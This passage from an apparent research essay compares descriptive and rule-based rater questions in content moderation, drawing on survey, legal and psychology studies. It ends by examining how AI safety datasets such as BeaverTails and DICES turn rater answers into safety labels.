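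The threats show most clearly how asking whether a post should be removed differs from asking whether it breaks a rule. In the post, the writer threatened to punch the next member of the group in the face, which Pradel and colleagues note fully violates the platforms' rules. Twitter's rule covered threats against any person or group, so a rater applying it would give the same answer for every target. But 52% of participants wanted the post removed or the account suspended when the target was LGBTQ people, compared with about 14% when it was a Christian truck driver. In the truck driver's case, more than half wanted the platform to do nothing.

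Pradel and colleagues didn't ask whether the posts broke a rule, so we don't know how many participants thought a post was a violation but would have left it up anyway. Ranking "threatening" above "civil" is also easier than deciding that a post is threatening enough to count. The sample leaned Democratic, and Democrats were generally more willing to moderate, so the wider American public might want even less removed.

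A newer survey, involving several of the same researchers, seems to show the opposite. Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026), in *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, showed 13,475 people in ten countries a post modeled on X's (formerly Twitter's) own example of a rule violation. The post called its targets "filthy animals" and demanded that they be punished. Choosing from the same five responses, 72.4% picked removal or suspension and only about 7% would have done nothing.

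The two surveys' results are closer than these headline figures suggest. In the survey by Theocharis and colleagues, 56.1% of participants in the United States chose removal or suspension, against 82.1% in France. When the post attacked someone for their sexual orientation, the American figure was 59.8%, not far from the 52% that Pradel and colleagues found for the threat against LGBTQ people. The surveys roughly agree when the posts are severe, the targets are similar and the country is the same. The low numbers in the earlier study come largely from milder posts and less sympathetic targets. Theocharis and colleagues also introduced their post as one "attacking a person because" of skin color or ethnicity, gender, or sexual orientation. This settled part of the factual question in advance, whereas participants in the earlier study had to notice the attack themselves.

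People also answer differently when the question is about a category instead of a post. In a ten-country survey by the University of Oxford and the Technical University of Munich, 79% of respondents, and 63% of Americans, thought platforms should remove incitements to violence, according to Cherwell's *Oxford study reveals support for online content moderation over freedom of speech* (2025). Technical University of Munich's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms* (2025) likewise reports that most people, including most Americans, want platforms to restrict threats and defamation. The 79% and 63% figures are far higher than the 14% for the threatened truck driver, though the comparison is loose because the samples differ. People can apparently support a rule against threats without wanting it enforced in every case.

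Political values also affect what people want removed. Before showing the post, Theocharis and colleagues asked participants to weigh freedom of speech against the harm it might cause. Between participants at the 10th and 90th percentiles of that scale, support for removal or suspension differed by 11 percentage points in Slovakia and by 30 in Sweden and the United States. A platform needs this information if it wants to know what its users would accept. But it should not use a removal question to identify posts that break its existing policy, because the labels would partly record the raters' views on free speech.

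### Detailed guidelines and agreement

Ross and colleagues concluded that raters need more detailed instructions than a definition. Röttger and colleagues later ran an experiment that supports this conclusion. They recruited 60 Mechanical Turk workers in the United Kingdom, divided them at random into three groups of 20, and had everyone label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. They chose only tweets on which three earlier raters had split two to one. The majority had called half of these tweets hateful and the other half not hateful.

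The first group gave their personal opinions and were told to ignore what other people might think. The second group answered the prescriptive question about hate speech criteria, with detailed guidelines. The third group answered the same question with only a short definition: a post is hate speech if it is abusive and targets a protected group or someone for belonging to one.

To compare the groups, Röttger and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects the raters' agreement for chance. Imagine that 15 of 20 raters call a tweet hateful. There are 190 possible pairs of raters, of which 105 agree that it is hateful and 10 agree that it isn't, so 115 of 190 pairs agree, or 61%. Averaging this over all tweets gives the observed agreement. Chance agreement depends on how often raters use each label overall. If a fifth of all answers are "hateful", two answers picked at random will match with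 probability 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68. Kappa is then

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

With observed agreement of 74%, this comes to (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19. The value is low because the raters would agree on 68% of the pairs even if they answered at random in the same proportions.

The opinion group had 74% agreement and a kappa of 0.20, the group with the short definition had 73% and 0.15, and the group with detailed guidelines had 94% and 0.78. The short-definition group therefore agreed no more than the opinion group, which is consistent with the results of Ross and colleagues, whose definition was also only a few lines long. The opinion group's 74% would probably be higher for ordinary tweets, since Röttger and colleagues picked disputed ones and balanced men and women in each group to encourage disagreement.

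The experiment doesn't quite isolate the effect of the guidelines. In the prompts that Röttger and colleagues published, only the second group was asked to disregard its feelings, a request missing from the short-definition prompt. That request could therefore explain some of the gain, though it seems unlikely to explain most of it. Heineking (2024), in *Trigger Warnings in Fanfiction*, tried to separate these factors in a study of warnings about abuse, using a language model to simulate raters from different backgrounds. Asking about a specific kind of abuse instead of abuse in general raised agreement even when the prompt invited personal opinion. A prompt that discouraged opinion and gave examples raised it further. Simulated raters are weak evidence about people, but the result suggests that asking a more specific question raises agreement by itself.

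We can't tell from higher agreement whether the labels became harsher, because raters can agree perfectly whether their manual leads them to call nearly everything hateful or almost nothing. Röttger and colleagues don't report how many tweets each group called hateful, but we can narrow it down by working backward from the kappa formula. If their agreement figures are averages over pairs of raters, one of the two labels made up about 20% of the answers in both the opinion group and the short-definition group, and about 17% in the guidelines group.

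The formula gives the same result whichever label is rarer. If "hateful" was rare in all three groups, the guidelines lowered its share by about 3 points, and if it was common in all three, they raised it by about the same amount. It could also have been rare in one group and common in another, a shift of around 60 points. Counting the individual labels, which Röttger and colleagues released, would show which of these happened. Until someone does, the study shouldn't be cited as evidence for or against the claim that rules make raters stricter.

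Balagopalan and colleagues class both the opinion question and the guidelines question as descriptive, so they would exclude it from that argument anyway. They cite Röttger and colleagues as an example of the common assumption that factual judgments are good enough for training a model that has to exercise judgment.

Still, a rater who finds the relevant clause in a manual and decides that a post fits it is doing much of what a moderator does. The disagreement matters only if adding "and therefore violates our policy" changes the rater's answer. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same detailed manual and changing only the final question. Röttger and colleagues also changed the manual, so their results can't isolate the effect of the question.

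### The same questions on different screens

Even a form's layout can change labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 American raters label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. All raters completed a tutorial with the same definitions and examples. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of five layouts and collected three answers per tweet in each layout.

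| Layout | Labeled hate speech | Labeled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| One screen: tick hate speech, offensive language, both or neither | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

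The share of hate speech labels varied by 6.7 points and the share of offensive language labels by 7.4, even though the definitions stayed the same. The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Raters may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing both options together may have made them think harder about the difference. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is also the most common layout, because it needs the fewest clicks.

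The order of the questions also affected the labels, at least when raters went through the whole batch twice. Raters labeled more items as hate speech when that question came first, and the same was true of offensive language. Kern and colleagues suggest that raters were tired or bored by the second pass, though they didn't test this.

The effect on trained models was modest. The researchers trained a separate BERT classifier on the labels from each layout and tested all of them on the combined labels from every layout. Balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on positive and negative labels, ranged from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech and from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language. Models did no better on labels from their own layout than on labels from the others. In the 2023 experiment, by contrast, training and testing on the same kind of label gave a clear advantage. Layout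 seems to have changed how readily raters ticked a box without giving the models five different standards to learn, whereas switching from feature questions to a rule question may have changed the standard itself. The comparison is rough, since the two teams used different data and measures.

The 7-point spread that Kern and colleagues produced by rearranging screens complicates the 2023 experiment. The experiment's average gaps for clothing and comments were similar in size, at under 8 points, and its descriptive and normative tasks differed in form as well as meaning, so we can't confidently attribute all of those gaps to the rule question. The gaps of 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs are much harder to explain this way because they are at least twice as large as any layout effect reported here. However, Kern and colleagues worked only with tweets, and nobody knows whether layout matters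 more for photographs.

In a supporting result from 2023, descriptive raters reported nearly every feature more often than normative raters did, but some of that difference may also come from the question layout. The descriptive raters answered yes or no for each feature, while the normative raters marked the features that justified their verdict, which sounds more like ticking boxes on a list. Kern and colleagues got fewer positive answers from a list than from separate questions. Layout wouldn't explain the difference in verdicts, because the normative raters answered the violation question with a yes or no.

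### Where the results clash with the 2023 experiment

Ross and colleagues found that showing people a rule made them more willing to ban tweets, while Balagopalan and colleagues found in 2023 that judging against a rule made people less likely to report violations. Both findings can hold because the studies made different comparisons. Ross and colleagues asked about removal with and without the rule. Balagopalan and colleagues did not ask about removal, and compared judgments against a rule with answers to questions about features.

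The percentages from Ross and colleagues fit the later experiment fairly well. People called 40% of the tweets hate speech by their own judgment, said 33% fell under Twitter's rule, and wanted 18% banned when they hadn't been shown a rule. A rule could therefore lead raters to flag more tweets than they would want removed but fewer than they would call hateful, though the difference between 40% and 33% is uncertain.

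The near-perfect match between the two answers in the group that saw the rule is harder to reconcile with the 2023 findings by Balagopalan and colleagues. If people are reluctant to judge something a violation, we might expect them to be even more reluctant to ban it, but this group almost never was. One likely reason is that the same people answered both questions in a row with the rule on the screen, and had already used it to decide what was hate speech. Balagopalan and colleagues avoided this problem by using separate groups. If a developer tries both questions on one small team and finds no gap, the only reason may be that people try to keep their answers consistent.

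The surveys don't contradict the 2023 result, but it shouldn't be read as showing that people are generally lenient once a judgment has consequences. Nearly three quarters of the respondents in ten countries wanted the platform to remove the "filthy animals" post or suspend its author. That post was about as clear a violation as the researchers could write. The 2023 items included many that were harder to judge, and a reluctance to condemn can affect the label much more when a rater is already unsure.

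## Explanations for the gap between factual and rule questions

An explanation of the 2023 result has to account for why raters found fewer violations under the rule question, why the gaps were larger for meals and dogs, and why raters reported individual features less often. Balagopalan and colleagues point out that prejudice is an unlikely cause, because the largest gaps were for meals and dogs, where bias against a protected group could have little effect.

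### When a false accusation costs more than a miss

Balagopalan and colleagues noticed that raters gave the benefit of the doubt in close cases. They suggest that wrongly calling a skirt a violation may harm another person, while wrongly calling it short is only a factual mistake. If so, two raters could see a skirt the same way and still answer differently when one is asked whether it is short and the other whether it breaks the rule.

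Decision theory has a simple model of this. Let p be the rater's probability that the skirt is short, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. A "yes" is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. A "no" has an expected cost of p × C_FN. "Yes" is the cheaper answer when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If both errors cost the same, the threshold is 0.5. If a false accusation costs twice as much as a missed violation, it is 2/3. A rater who is 60% sure that a skirt is short will then report the feature but not the violation, without having changed any belief about the skirt. ("Short" has no exact boundary, so p has to mean something like the chance that the office manager would call the skirt short.)

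People seem to set high thresholds when they judge others. Simon and Mahan (1971), in *Quantifying Burdens of Proof*, played a recorded homicide trial to 69 people on jury duty and 88 sociology students, and later asked how likely guilt would have to be for them to convict. The median juror wanted 8.6 chances in 10 and the median student 9.1. By the formula, someone with a threshold of t treats convicting an innocent person as t / (1 − t) times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, which is about six times as bad for the median juror.

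Civil cases have a lower standard, the "preponderance of the evidence", which judges took to mean slightly more than half. The median juror wanted 7.5 chances in 10, which implies a ratio of three to one. In criminal cases, the median threshold rose with the seriousness of the charge, from 7.5 for petty larceny to 9.5 for murder.

People may not apply these stated thresholds. Among jurors who estimated the probability of guilt before voting, those who voted to convict had given an average estimate of only 6.8 out of 10, although jurors with unusually low thresholds would be overrepresented in that group.

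A fairly mild reluctance to accuse could produce the 2023 gap, without a standard as strict as the jurors'. If raters' confidence that a feature was present were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, raising the threshold for answering "yes" from 50% to 67% would remove about 17 points of "yes" answers, which is about the size of the gap for meals and dogs. A threshold of 86% would remove 36 points, far more than the gap in any of the four settings. This is only an illustration, because nobody measured the raters' confidence.

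The model also fits several details of the experiment. It predicts that raters will change their answers mainly on close calls, as they did for meals, and that their ratings of individual features will drop along with their verdicts. It also predicts that asking about "compliance" instead of "violation" will have no effect, since a wrong accusation does the same harm under either wording.

The pattern across settings fits the model less well. If raters were afraid of harming someone, we might expect the largest gaps for clothes and comments, where there is a person to accuse, but those settings had the smallest. Perhaps raters felt sorry for a dog that might lose its home. They may also have thought that leaving a threatening comment online would do harm, which would raise C_FN and bring the threshold back down. The meals may also have included more close calls. The size of the gap depends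 on both the threshold and how many judgments fall just below it, so the model can fit almost any ranking of the four settings and is hard to refute with these data.

### Three chances to make a mistake

Part of the gap may come from random error rather than psychology, because three feature questions give a rater three chances to report a violation by mistake. If raters get 5% of answers wrong, independently, the feature questions will produce a false violation for about 14% (1 − 0.95³) of outfits with none of the banned features, compared with 5% for a single question about the rule.

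Mistakes in the other direction don't cancel this out. If the outfit has one banned feature, the descriptive rater's answers fail to indicate a violation only if the rater overlooks that feature and doesn't mistakenly report either of the others. The chance of this is 0.05 × 0.95², or about 4.5%, almost the same as the 5% for the direct question.

Suppose half the items in a set break the code through a single feature and the other half don't break it. Error rates of 5% would make the descriptive labels about 5 points harsher on average. The gaps for clothing and comments were under 8 points, so ordinary carelessness could account for much of them. To produce a 15-point gap for meals or dogs, raters would have to get about one answer in six wrong, which seems too many for workers who had to pass attention checks. Mistakes that occur together, as when a careless rater clicks "yes" three times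 in a row, would inflate the labels less than independent ones.

This arithmetic can't explain the gaps on single features, since each group answered only one question about each feature. (The raters who judged violations chose yes or no for each feature, as the descriptive raters did, so the effect of checkbox lists on hate speech labels is a poor explanation too.)

An "any feature" rule can also make descriptive labels more lenient. Suppose a rater thinks each of three independent features has a 30% chance of being present. The rater answers "no" three times, so the rule produces no violation. But the probability that at least one feature is present is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If asked directly whether the item is a violation, a rater who considers false positives and false negatives equally bad should say yes. The rule can thus lower the number of violations when raters mildly suspect several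 features at once, although it raises the number when they make occasional mistakes on clear items.

### Rules read with their purpose

People sometimes deny that someone broke a rule even when they have no doubt about the facts. A model based only on the rater's uncertainty and how bad each error would be can't explain this, because a rater who is certain that the feature is present (p = 1) should say "yes" however bad a false accusation would be.

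Legal philosophers have argued about such cases since 1958, when H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller debated a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Hart held that the text alone settles clear cases, such as an ordinary car. Fuller asked about a working military truck that local patriots want to put on a pedestal as a memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but Fuller thought the rule obviously didn't cover it, because the rule's purpose was something like keeping visitors safe.

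In *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020) tested how ordinary people, most of them Brazilian, handle cases like this. In their first study, a restaurant had banned dogs after one disturbed its customers. Participants were confident that a guide dog was a dog (6.45 on a scale from 1 to 7), but only 48% said that bringing it in broke the rule, compared with 96% for a badly behaved dog.

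Purpose doesn't seem to fully explain this result. Another customer carried in a dog so quiet that people could mistake it for a toy. Participants thought it would bother customers about as little as the guide dog, yet 90% said it broke the rule. Most people apparently know that guide dogs get an exception and read that unwritten exception into the rule.

A second study used four rules, including the one about vehicles, and varied whether an action went against the text, the purpose, both or neither. People were more likely to see a violation when the action broke only the text (a probability of 0.62) than when it defeated only the purpose (0.22). Text therefore counted for more, but people still saw no violation more than a third of the time when an action broke only the text.

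Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014), in *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, also found that purpose can affect judgments in both directions. They asked American participants to imagine driving at 57 miles per hour where the limit was 55. Three quarters said this was illegal, and none thought they should get a ticket. In another scenario, a disabled driver borrowed a friend's car and parked in a disabled space without the required license plate. 83.3% called this illegal, though it broke only the letter of the law. When the driver had the plate but no disability, the parking complied with the letter of the law, but 23.3% called it illegal.

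The rule question reduced violations in all four settings of the 2023 experiment, even though considering a rule's purpose can add violations as well as remove them. The selection of items may explain this. Every item arguably had a banned feature, so raters had many chances to excuse something harmless that the rule's text covered, such as a large but placid dog. They had few chances to condemn something harmful that the text left out, such as a comment that reveals a stranger's home address.

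Struchiner and colleagues' third study, whose design closely resembles that of the 2023 experiment, supports this reading. For 24 borderline cases, one group judged whether the action fitted the words of the rule ("Felipe sent a text message while driving") and another judged whether the person broke the rule. Judgments about rule-breaking were not generally more lenient. The rule question scored lower in 11 cases and higher in 13, and the two averages were almost identical, at 3.92 and 3.96 out of 7.

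The differences in individual cases could be large. In a case about a ban on eating in class, where people saw little to blame, agreement was 6.22 for the text and 3.87 for the rule. In a drunk-driving case, where people strongly blamed the driver, it was 2.67 for the text and 3.90 for the rule. Each case had only about ten ratings per question, so these figures are rough. People also answered on a scale of agreement, which let them express doubt without committing to an accusation. If they consider one kind of mistake worse than the other, that might affect their answers only when they have to choose between yes and no.

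Excuses can have an even stronger effect than purpose. Turri and Blouw's *Excuse Validation* includes a story about a driver, Doreen, whose faulty speedometer shows the limit of 55 miles per hour when she is driving at 60. Across five stories of this kind, 92% of participants said the person shouldn't be criticized, and only half agreed that the behavior was in any sense incorrect. In a second group, asked only whether the person broke the rules, 56% said yes.

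Participants understood the facts. Answers in the first experiment counted only if the participant correctly stated both the speed limit and Doreen's true speed. Participants were also generally willing to apply rules. When a story said only that a chess player took 45 seconds over a move with a 30-second limit, or added a vague excuse, such as someone having tricked him, 93 of 95 participants said he broke the rules.

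Turri and Blouw think people avoid saying "broke the rules" because it sounds like blame. When participants could answer "unintentionally broke the rules", 91% chose it over "did not break the rules". In a later experiment, 41% of participants said that a technician had not broken the rules and then, on the next screen, that he had broken them unintentionally.

Excuses probably contributed little to the 2023 gap, since a photograph of a plate of food comes with no story about a faulty instrument. Such photographs are more like the bare chess example, in which nearly everyone applied the rule. Unwritten exceptions and doubts about the rule's purpose are more likely explanations, especially for the meal and dog codes, which raters may have found too broad. They would also explain the lower feature counts if raters took the feature questions to mean "which of these justifies your verdict?" If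 raters were only reporting what they saw, it is harder to explain why someone who would let a large dog stay would deny that it is large.

### When the verdict changes the facts

Perhaps raters who lean toward "no violation" actually come to see the skirt as longer. In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction* (Holyoak and Simon, 1999), students rated each of a set of arguments from −5 to 5, without knowing that the arguments related to a lawsuit. They then read about a software company suing an investor over a damaging internet post, reached a verdict and rated the arguments again. The verdicts were almost evenly split, with 26 for the company and 22 for the investor, but three quarters of the participants were highly confident. Their ratings had shifted to support the side they chose. Someone who decided for the investor, for example, would now find it more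 plausible that he had meant to protect others and that the internet was like a telephone system.

This *coherence effect* should push raters who suspect a violation toward reporting more features, and raters who doubt one toward reporting fewer. By itself, it explains stronger disagreement between raters but not the lower average in all four settings. If something else, such as the fear of a false accusation, led raters to answer "no violation" in most close cases, the coherence effect could explain why the feature answers fell along with the verdicts.

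The abstract of *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* reports a result that fits this combination. Changing the standard of proof in a legal case changed how many people reached each verdict, but their evaluations of the evidence still shifted toward their decision in the same pattern. A demanding standard might therefore determine the verdict, and people might then adjust their view of the facts to fit it.

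An older experiment seems to show the opposite. Simon and Mahan asked half their participants for a verdict straight after the trial. The other half first estimated the probability that the defendant had committed the act, then gave a verdict. Those who considered the facts first were more lenient, with guilty verdicts from 38% of jurors, compared with 51% in the verdict-only group, and from 9% of students, compared with 20%. The groups had 32 to 44 people each, so either difference could easily be due to chance, though both are in the same direction.

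This doesn't contradict the 2023 result, because the same people in that study gave both the estimate and the verdict. They put a number on their doubts, then decided for themselves whether it was high enough. Descriptive raters never made that decision, since software turned their answers into verdicts. If asking about facts first makes people cautious, it does so only when they also give the verdict.

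Balagopalan and colleagues reject the coherence effect as an explanation of their result, partly because they found no significant difference when raters considered the features before giving a verdict. But this check shows only that the order of the answers doesn't matter. A rater who already knows the code can lean toward a verdict while looking at the photograph, before answering anything. Because of this possibility, Holyoak and Simon had some participants rate the arguments an extra time before the final verdict, while they were supposedly waiting for another judge's decision.

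They also point out that people in coherence studies hear complicated evidence over time, whereas their raters applied a simple rule on a single screen. This is a better objection, since three features of a photograph leave less to reinterpret than a lawsuit does. But it isn't conclusive, because the theory Holyoak and Simon tested grew out of a model of how people recognize letters and words, which they do in a fraction of a second. Balagopalan and colleagues add that the jury study concerned verdicts after group deliberation, but Simon and Mahan found the same pattern in verdicts people gave before any discussion.

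Their remaining argument is that no rater changed a factual judgment, because different people answered the two sets of questions. That is true, but it doesn't rule out a coherence effect. If knowing the rule affects how people see the skirt from the start, the two groups will differ even though nobody revises an answer.

The coherence effect would also matter for courts that use a *special verdict*, in which the jury answers separate factual questions and the judge applies the law to the answers. These answers resemble descriptive labels, except that jurors usually have a good idea of what is at stake. If they can tell which answer leads to which outcome, the outcome they prefer may influence their factual answers, even though the questions are separate.

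### Which label is right?

Balagopalan and colleagues defend the direct verdict, saying their raters "are not obviously making errors of judgment". They observe that many institutions don't settle the facts first and then apply the rule. Juries usually report only "guilty" or "not guilty". Justices of the US Supreme Court vote on the outcome before one of them writes the reasons, and officials often give reasons for tax and safety decisions only if somebody objects.

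Leniency in close calls is also accepted in law. The law article *Burden of Proof* explains that the strictness of the standard determines how errors divide between wrongly holding people liable and wrongly letting them off. A criminal court that convicted whenever guilt was slightly more likely than not would punish many more innocent people. On this view, the rater who reports a short skirt but no violation is acting as a fair judge would, and applying the if-then rule removes that caution.

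The opposing argument is that one banned feature is enough to violate the code, so a rater who believes that a dog is large and still finds no violation hasn't applied the code. If another rater applies it literally to an equally large dog, the second owner has a fair complaint. Garcia and colleagues warn that this kind of freedom invites discrimination, because officials can judge some groups by the spirit of a law and others by its letter. Settling the facts first at least makes such differences visible.

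Personal standards of proof also differ a lot. About a sixth of Simon and Mahan's jurors would have convicted if the probability of guilt was 50% or less, and over a third required certainty. If raters vary even half as much, a direct verdict mixes what a rater saw with how much proof that rater wanted, and people who use the label can't separate the two.

A developer can ask raters about explicit facts and still give the benefit of the doubt. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) note that in US criminal law, the reasonable-doubt standard applies to every element of an offense, not only to overall guilt. Similarly, a developer could ask raters how sure they are that a skirt is short and count it as short only if their confidence is above, say, 67%. The threshold would then be public, so people could dispute and change it, instead of each rater privately applying their own.

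Simon proposed a similar idea for juries, but over 90% of the judges she surveyed wanted to keep ordinary verdicts. They explained that probabilities "simply cannot encompass all the factors" in a decision about guilt. They have a point for many rules. For example, no threshold on the probability that an animal is a dog can enforce a rule that bans all dogs except guide dogs.

If a rater says the guide dog doesn't break the rule, whether that is a mistake depends on what a rule is. Struchiner and colleagues describe two explanations that fit their data equally well. One is that a rule is only its text, and people misapply it because they don't want to condemn someone who did nothing wrong. The other is that a rule also includes its purpose, so people who make the exception have understood it correctly.

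Which label is better therefore depends on why the descriptive label and the direct verdict differ. If raters made stray mistakes on separate questions, the descriptive label is wrong. If the difference comes from doubt about a vague feature, neither label is more accurate, and the developer should decide openly how much doubt to tolerate. The case for the direct verdict is strongest when raters supply a sensible exception that the code's author forgot, though adding the exception to the code would be even better, because the next rater may not think of it.

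### An experiment to separate the explanations

A new experiment could use a code that bans only one thing. One group would answer "Is this dog large?" The other would read that the building doesn't allow large dogs and answer "Does this dog violate the rule?" Both groups would answer one yes/no question on an identical screen, so stray mistakes would affect them equally. If the gap disappeared, the likely cause of the original gap would be stray mistakes adding up across three questions.

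The researchers could then vary the harm that each error does. A false accusation seems worse than a miss in most settings, but a miss may be worse at a school that bans nuts because a pupil has a severe allergy. If missing the nuts is four times as bad as rejecting a safe meal, the threshold for reporting a violation falls to 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. A rater who thinks there is a 30% chance that a meal contains nuts should then say "no" to the feature question and "yes" to the violation question. The cost model therefore predicts that the gap will reverse, with the rule question producing more violations. None of the other explanations clearly predicts this, so a reversal would be the most informative result.

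Some items should clearly show a banned feature but be harmless, such as a huge, sleepy guide dog where large dogs are banned. A gap on these items could come from an unwritten exception to the rule, but not from raters treating one kind of mistake as worse than the other, because that matters only when they are unsure.

A third group would read the whole rule, including its consequences, and report only how sure they are, from 0 to 100%, that the dog is large. The researchers would compare their answers with those of raters who had not seen the rule.

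| Explanation | Code with one feature | Missing a violation is worse | Feature obvious but harmless | Confidence in the feature after reading the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal costs | Gap remains | Gap reverses | No gap | Unchanged |
| Stray mistakes | Gap disappears | No effect | Little or no gap | Unchanged |
| Purpose and exceptions | Gap remains | Depends on the rule | Large gap | Unchanged |
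| Coherence | Gap only if raters already lean one way | Follows the new leaning | Little or no gap | Moves toward the favored verdict |

More than one of these causes probably contributes to the gap, and how much each contributes may differ between a dress code and a forum's rules. Each rater should judge only a few items, so that a few unusually strict raters don't create a difference that is mistaken for an effect of the question.

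## How AI safety and preference datasets put the question

Nobody has run that experiment on chatbot replies, but the published rating forms for AI output show which of these causes could affect the labels. Random mistakes can add up only where software combines several answers. Worry about making a false accusation can affect a label only if the rater knows that an answer amounts to an accusation. So for each dataset it helps to know what the rater answers, whether the rater knows the rule, and who combines the answers.

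### Toxicity scores that became rules

Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores comments automatically. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists its eight scores: toxicity, severe toxicity, insult, profanity, threat, identity attack, sexually explicit content and "likely to reject". The last is about what a moderator would do with the comment, while the other seven describe the comment itself. Civil Comments, which supplied forum comments for the 2023 experiment, has similar labels, including toxicity, insults and threats.

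A forum that bans insults can delete every comment whose insult score passes a cutoff. The forum's owner supplies this if-then rule long after the raters have finished, and the raters never see the forum's policy. Balagopalan and colleagues name Perspective API as a case where factual labels are used to enforce rules against toxic content. They found no public example of a system that automates verdicts from factual labels alone. They "strongly suspect" that this is standard practice, but developers disclose too little for anyone to prove it.

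"Toxic" is hardly a neutral feature, though. Like "hate speech", it may already strike a rater as half a verdict.

Developers later used the same scores to test language models. OpenAI tested InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 sentences with toxicity scores from Perspective API. Human raters also scored each text for toxicity from 0 to 2. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) includes their instructions, under which a 1 covered anything that "could be considered toxic by some people". A rater who saw nothing wrong with a text still had to give it a 1 if other people might object. Anyone who later counts every 1 as toxic therefore applies a stricter standard than the raters' own.

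### Fourteen categories and one verdict

Ji and colleagues at Peking University built BeaverTails, a dataset for training chatbots and filtering their output. The larger version has 333,963 safety labels for about 100,000 question-answer pairs. Most of the questions are attempts to provoke a harmful answer from a chatbot. A rater reads each question and answer together and checks the pair against 14 harm categories, such as privacy violation, self-harm and animal abuse. The pair counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any category, which is the same kind of if-then rule as the dress code's, with 14 features instead of three.

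However, the categories are less factual than "Is the skirt short?" Ji and colleagues first ask raters to consider whether the answer is safe, and they define several categories partly through verdicts, such as "strong subjective opinions are unsafe" under politics. These raters know what a positive answer means. They resemble the group in the 2023 experiment that answered feature questions with some context, but they know much more about the standard than that group did.

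Take a made-up exchange in which a user asks whether it is wrong to eat dog meat, and the chatbot replies that it is cruel and that no decent person would do it. It becomes "unsafe", and then affects a chatbot's training, as follows:

1. The rater goes through the 14 categories. The guidelines list eating dog meat as a controversial topic, on which a safe answer stays neutral and presents both sides. The rater marks that category and no other.
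2. One marked category is enough, so the pair gets the label "unsafe", the same label that instructions for building a bomb would get.
3. A rater then sees several replies to the question, with their safety labels attached, and ranks them by harmlessness. Every safe reply has to come above every unsafe one. Ji and colleagues call any other order "a logical error". A flat refusal to discuss the subject therefore beats the blunt opinion.
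4. The rankings train a *cost model*, which works like a reward model but scores harm. The researchers used it, together with a reward model for helpfulness, to adjust a chatbot.

If Ji and colleagues had simply asked whether the reply was harmful, the rater could easily have said no at the first step. The reply is rude, but it is hard to name anyone it would hurt. The category makes the label harsher here, and neither carelessness nor a fear of accusing people has anything to do with it. The researchers wanted a chatbot that stays neutral on such topics and wrote this into the definition. (Carelessness could matter elsewhere, since an error rate of just 1% per category would turn about 13% of harmless pairs unsafe.)

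A list of categories can also make labels more lenient. One example in the guidelines is a reply to "What happened on January 6th?" that describes a nonexistent Ukrainian presidential election on that day in 2021. Ji and colleagues classify the reply as safe because they count a falsehood as harmful only if it concerns safety, law or morality. A rater asked directly whether the reply was acceptable might well object to the invented election.

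For the first two weeks, the project asked raters directly about the safety of each pair as a whole and had them rank the replies in the same sitting. Raters and researchers often disagreed, particularly about whether a wrong answer is harmful and how a chatbot should handle subjects like gun control. The researchers rejected every batch. They then split the safety question into the 14 categories and moved the ranking to a separate stage, which raised agreement by about 15%. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to about 90%.

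"Agreement" here means agreement with the research team, so the result supports asking about features less strongly than it appears to. Ji and colleagues had also hired only people who matched at least 90% of the team's answers on a test. The new procedure evidently helped raters reproduce what the researchers wanted, but the agreement figures don't show whether it produced more "unsafe" labels than the old one.

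The raters also came to agree fairly well. Two raters gave the same safety label 81.68% of the time. About 55% of all labels were "unsafe", so they would agree about 51% of the time by chance, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.63. They agreed on which of two replies was less harmful only 60.91% of the time, even though the safety labels had already fixed the order of many pairs.

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, used a similar rule, but to study how views of chatbot safety vary between groups of people. To do this, they collected unusually many ratings, with 123 raters for each of 350 conversations and 60 to 70 for each of another 990. In all of these conversations, people had tried to provoke the chatbot. Raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to 16 safety questions in the smaller set and 24 in the larger. The questions covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation,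 political affiliation and violations of certain content policies.

These answers determine each rater's overall label for the conversation. The label is "unsafe" if the rater answered "yes" to any question, "unsure" if there was no "yes" but at least one "unsure", and "safe" if every answer was "no". In the smaller set, after the researchers removed 19 careless raters, just over 60% of the labels were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

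One of the policy questions covers promotion of brands, celebrities and products. If a chatbot recommends a brand of running shoe, a rater who answers "yes" to that question and "no" to every question about harm, bias, lies and politics has produced an "unsafe" label. The same rater would probably say no if asked directly whether the reply was unsafe. The company may have good reasons to keep its chatbot from advertising products, but "breaks the endorsement policy" would be a better name for that label.

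The crowd's labels were more lenient than an expert's, despite the many questions and the strict rule. Aroyo and colleagues compared the crowd's majority label with a label from a trust and safety expert, which five other experts checked. The two labels differed for 34% of the conversations. In 30% only the expert's label was "unsafe", and in 4% only the crowd's was. This doesn't contradict the 2023 result, because different people gave the two labels, and the experts were specialists who also write guidelines for raters. It does show that the choice of raters can matter more than the form of the question, since a long list of features won't make the majority label strict if most raters find none of them in the conversation.

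Safety datasets still use long lists of harms. BeaverTails-V, a 2025 successor that pairs questions with images, has nine main harm categories and twenty narrower ones, along with human preferences for helpfulness and safety, according to *SGM* (2025).

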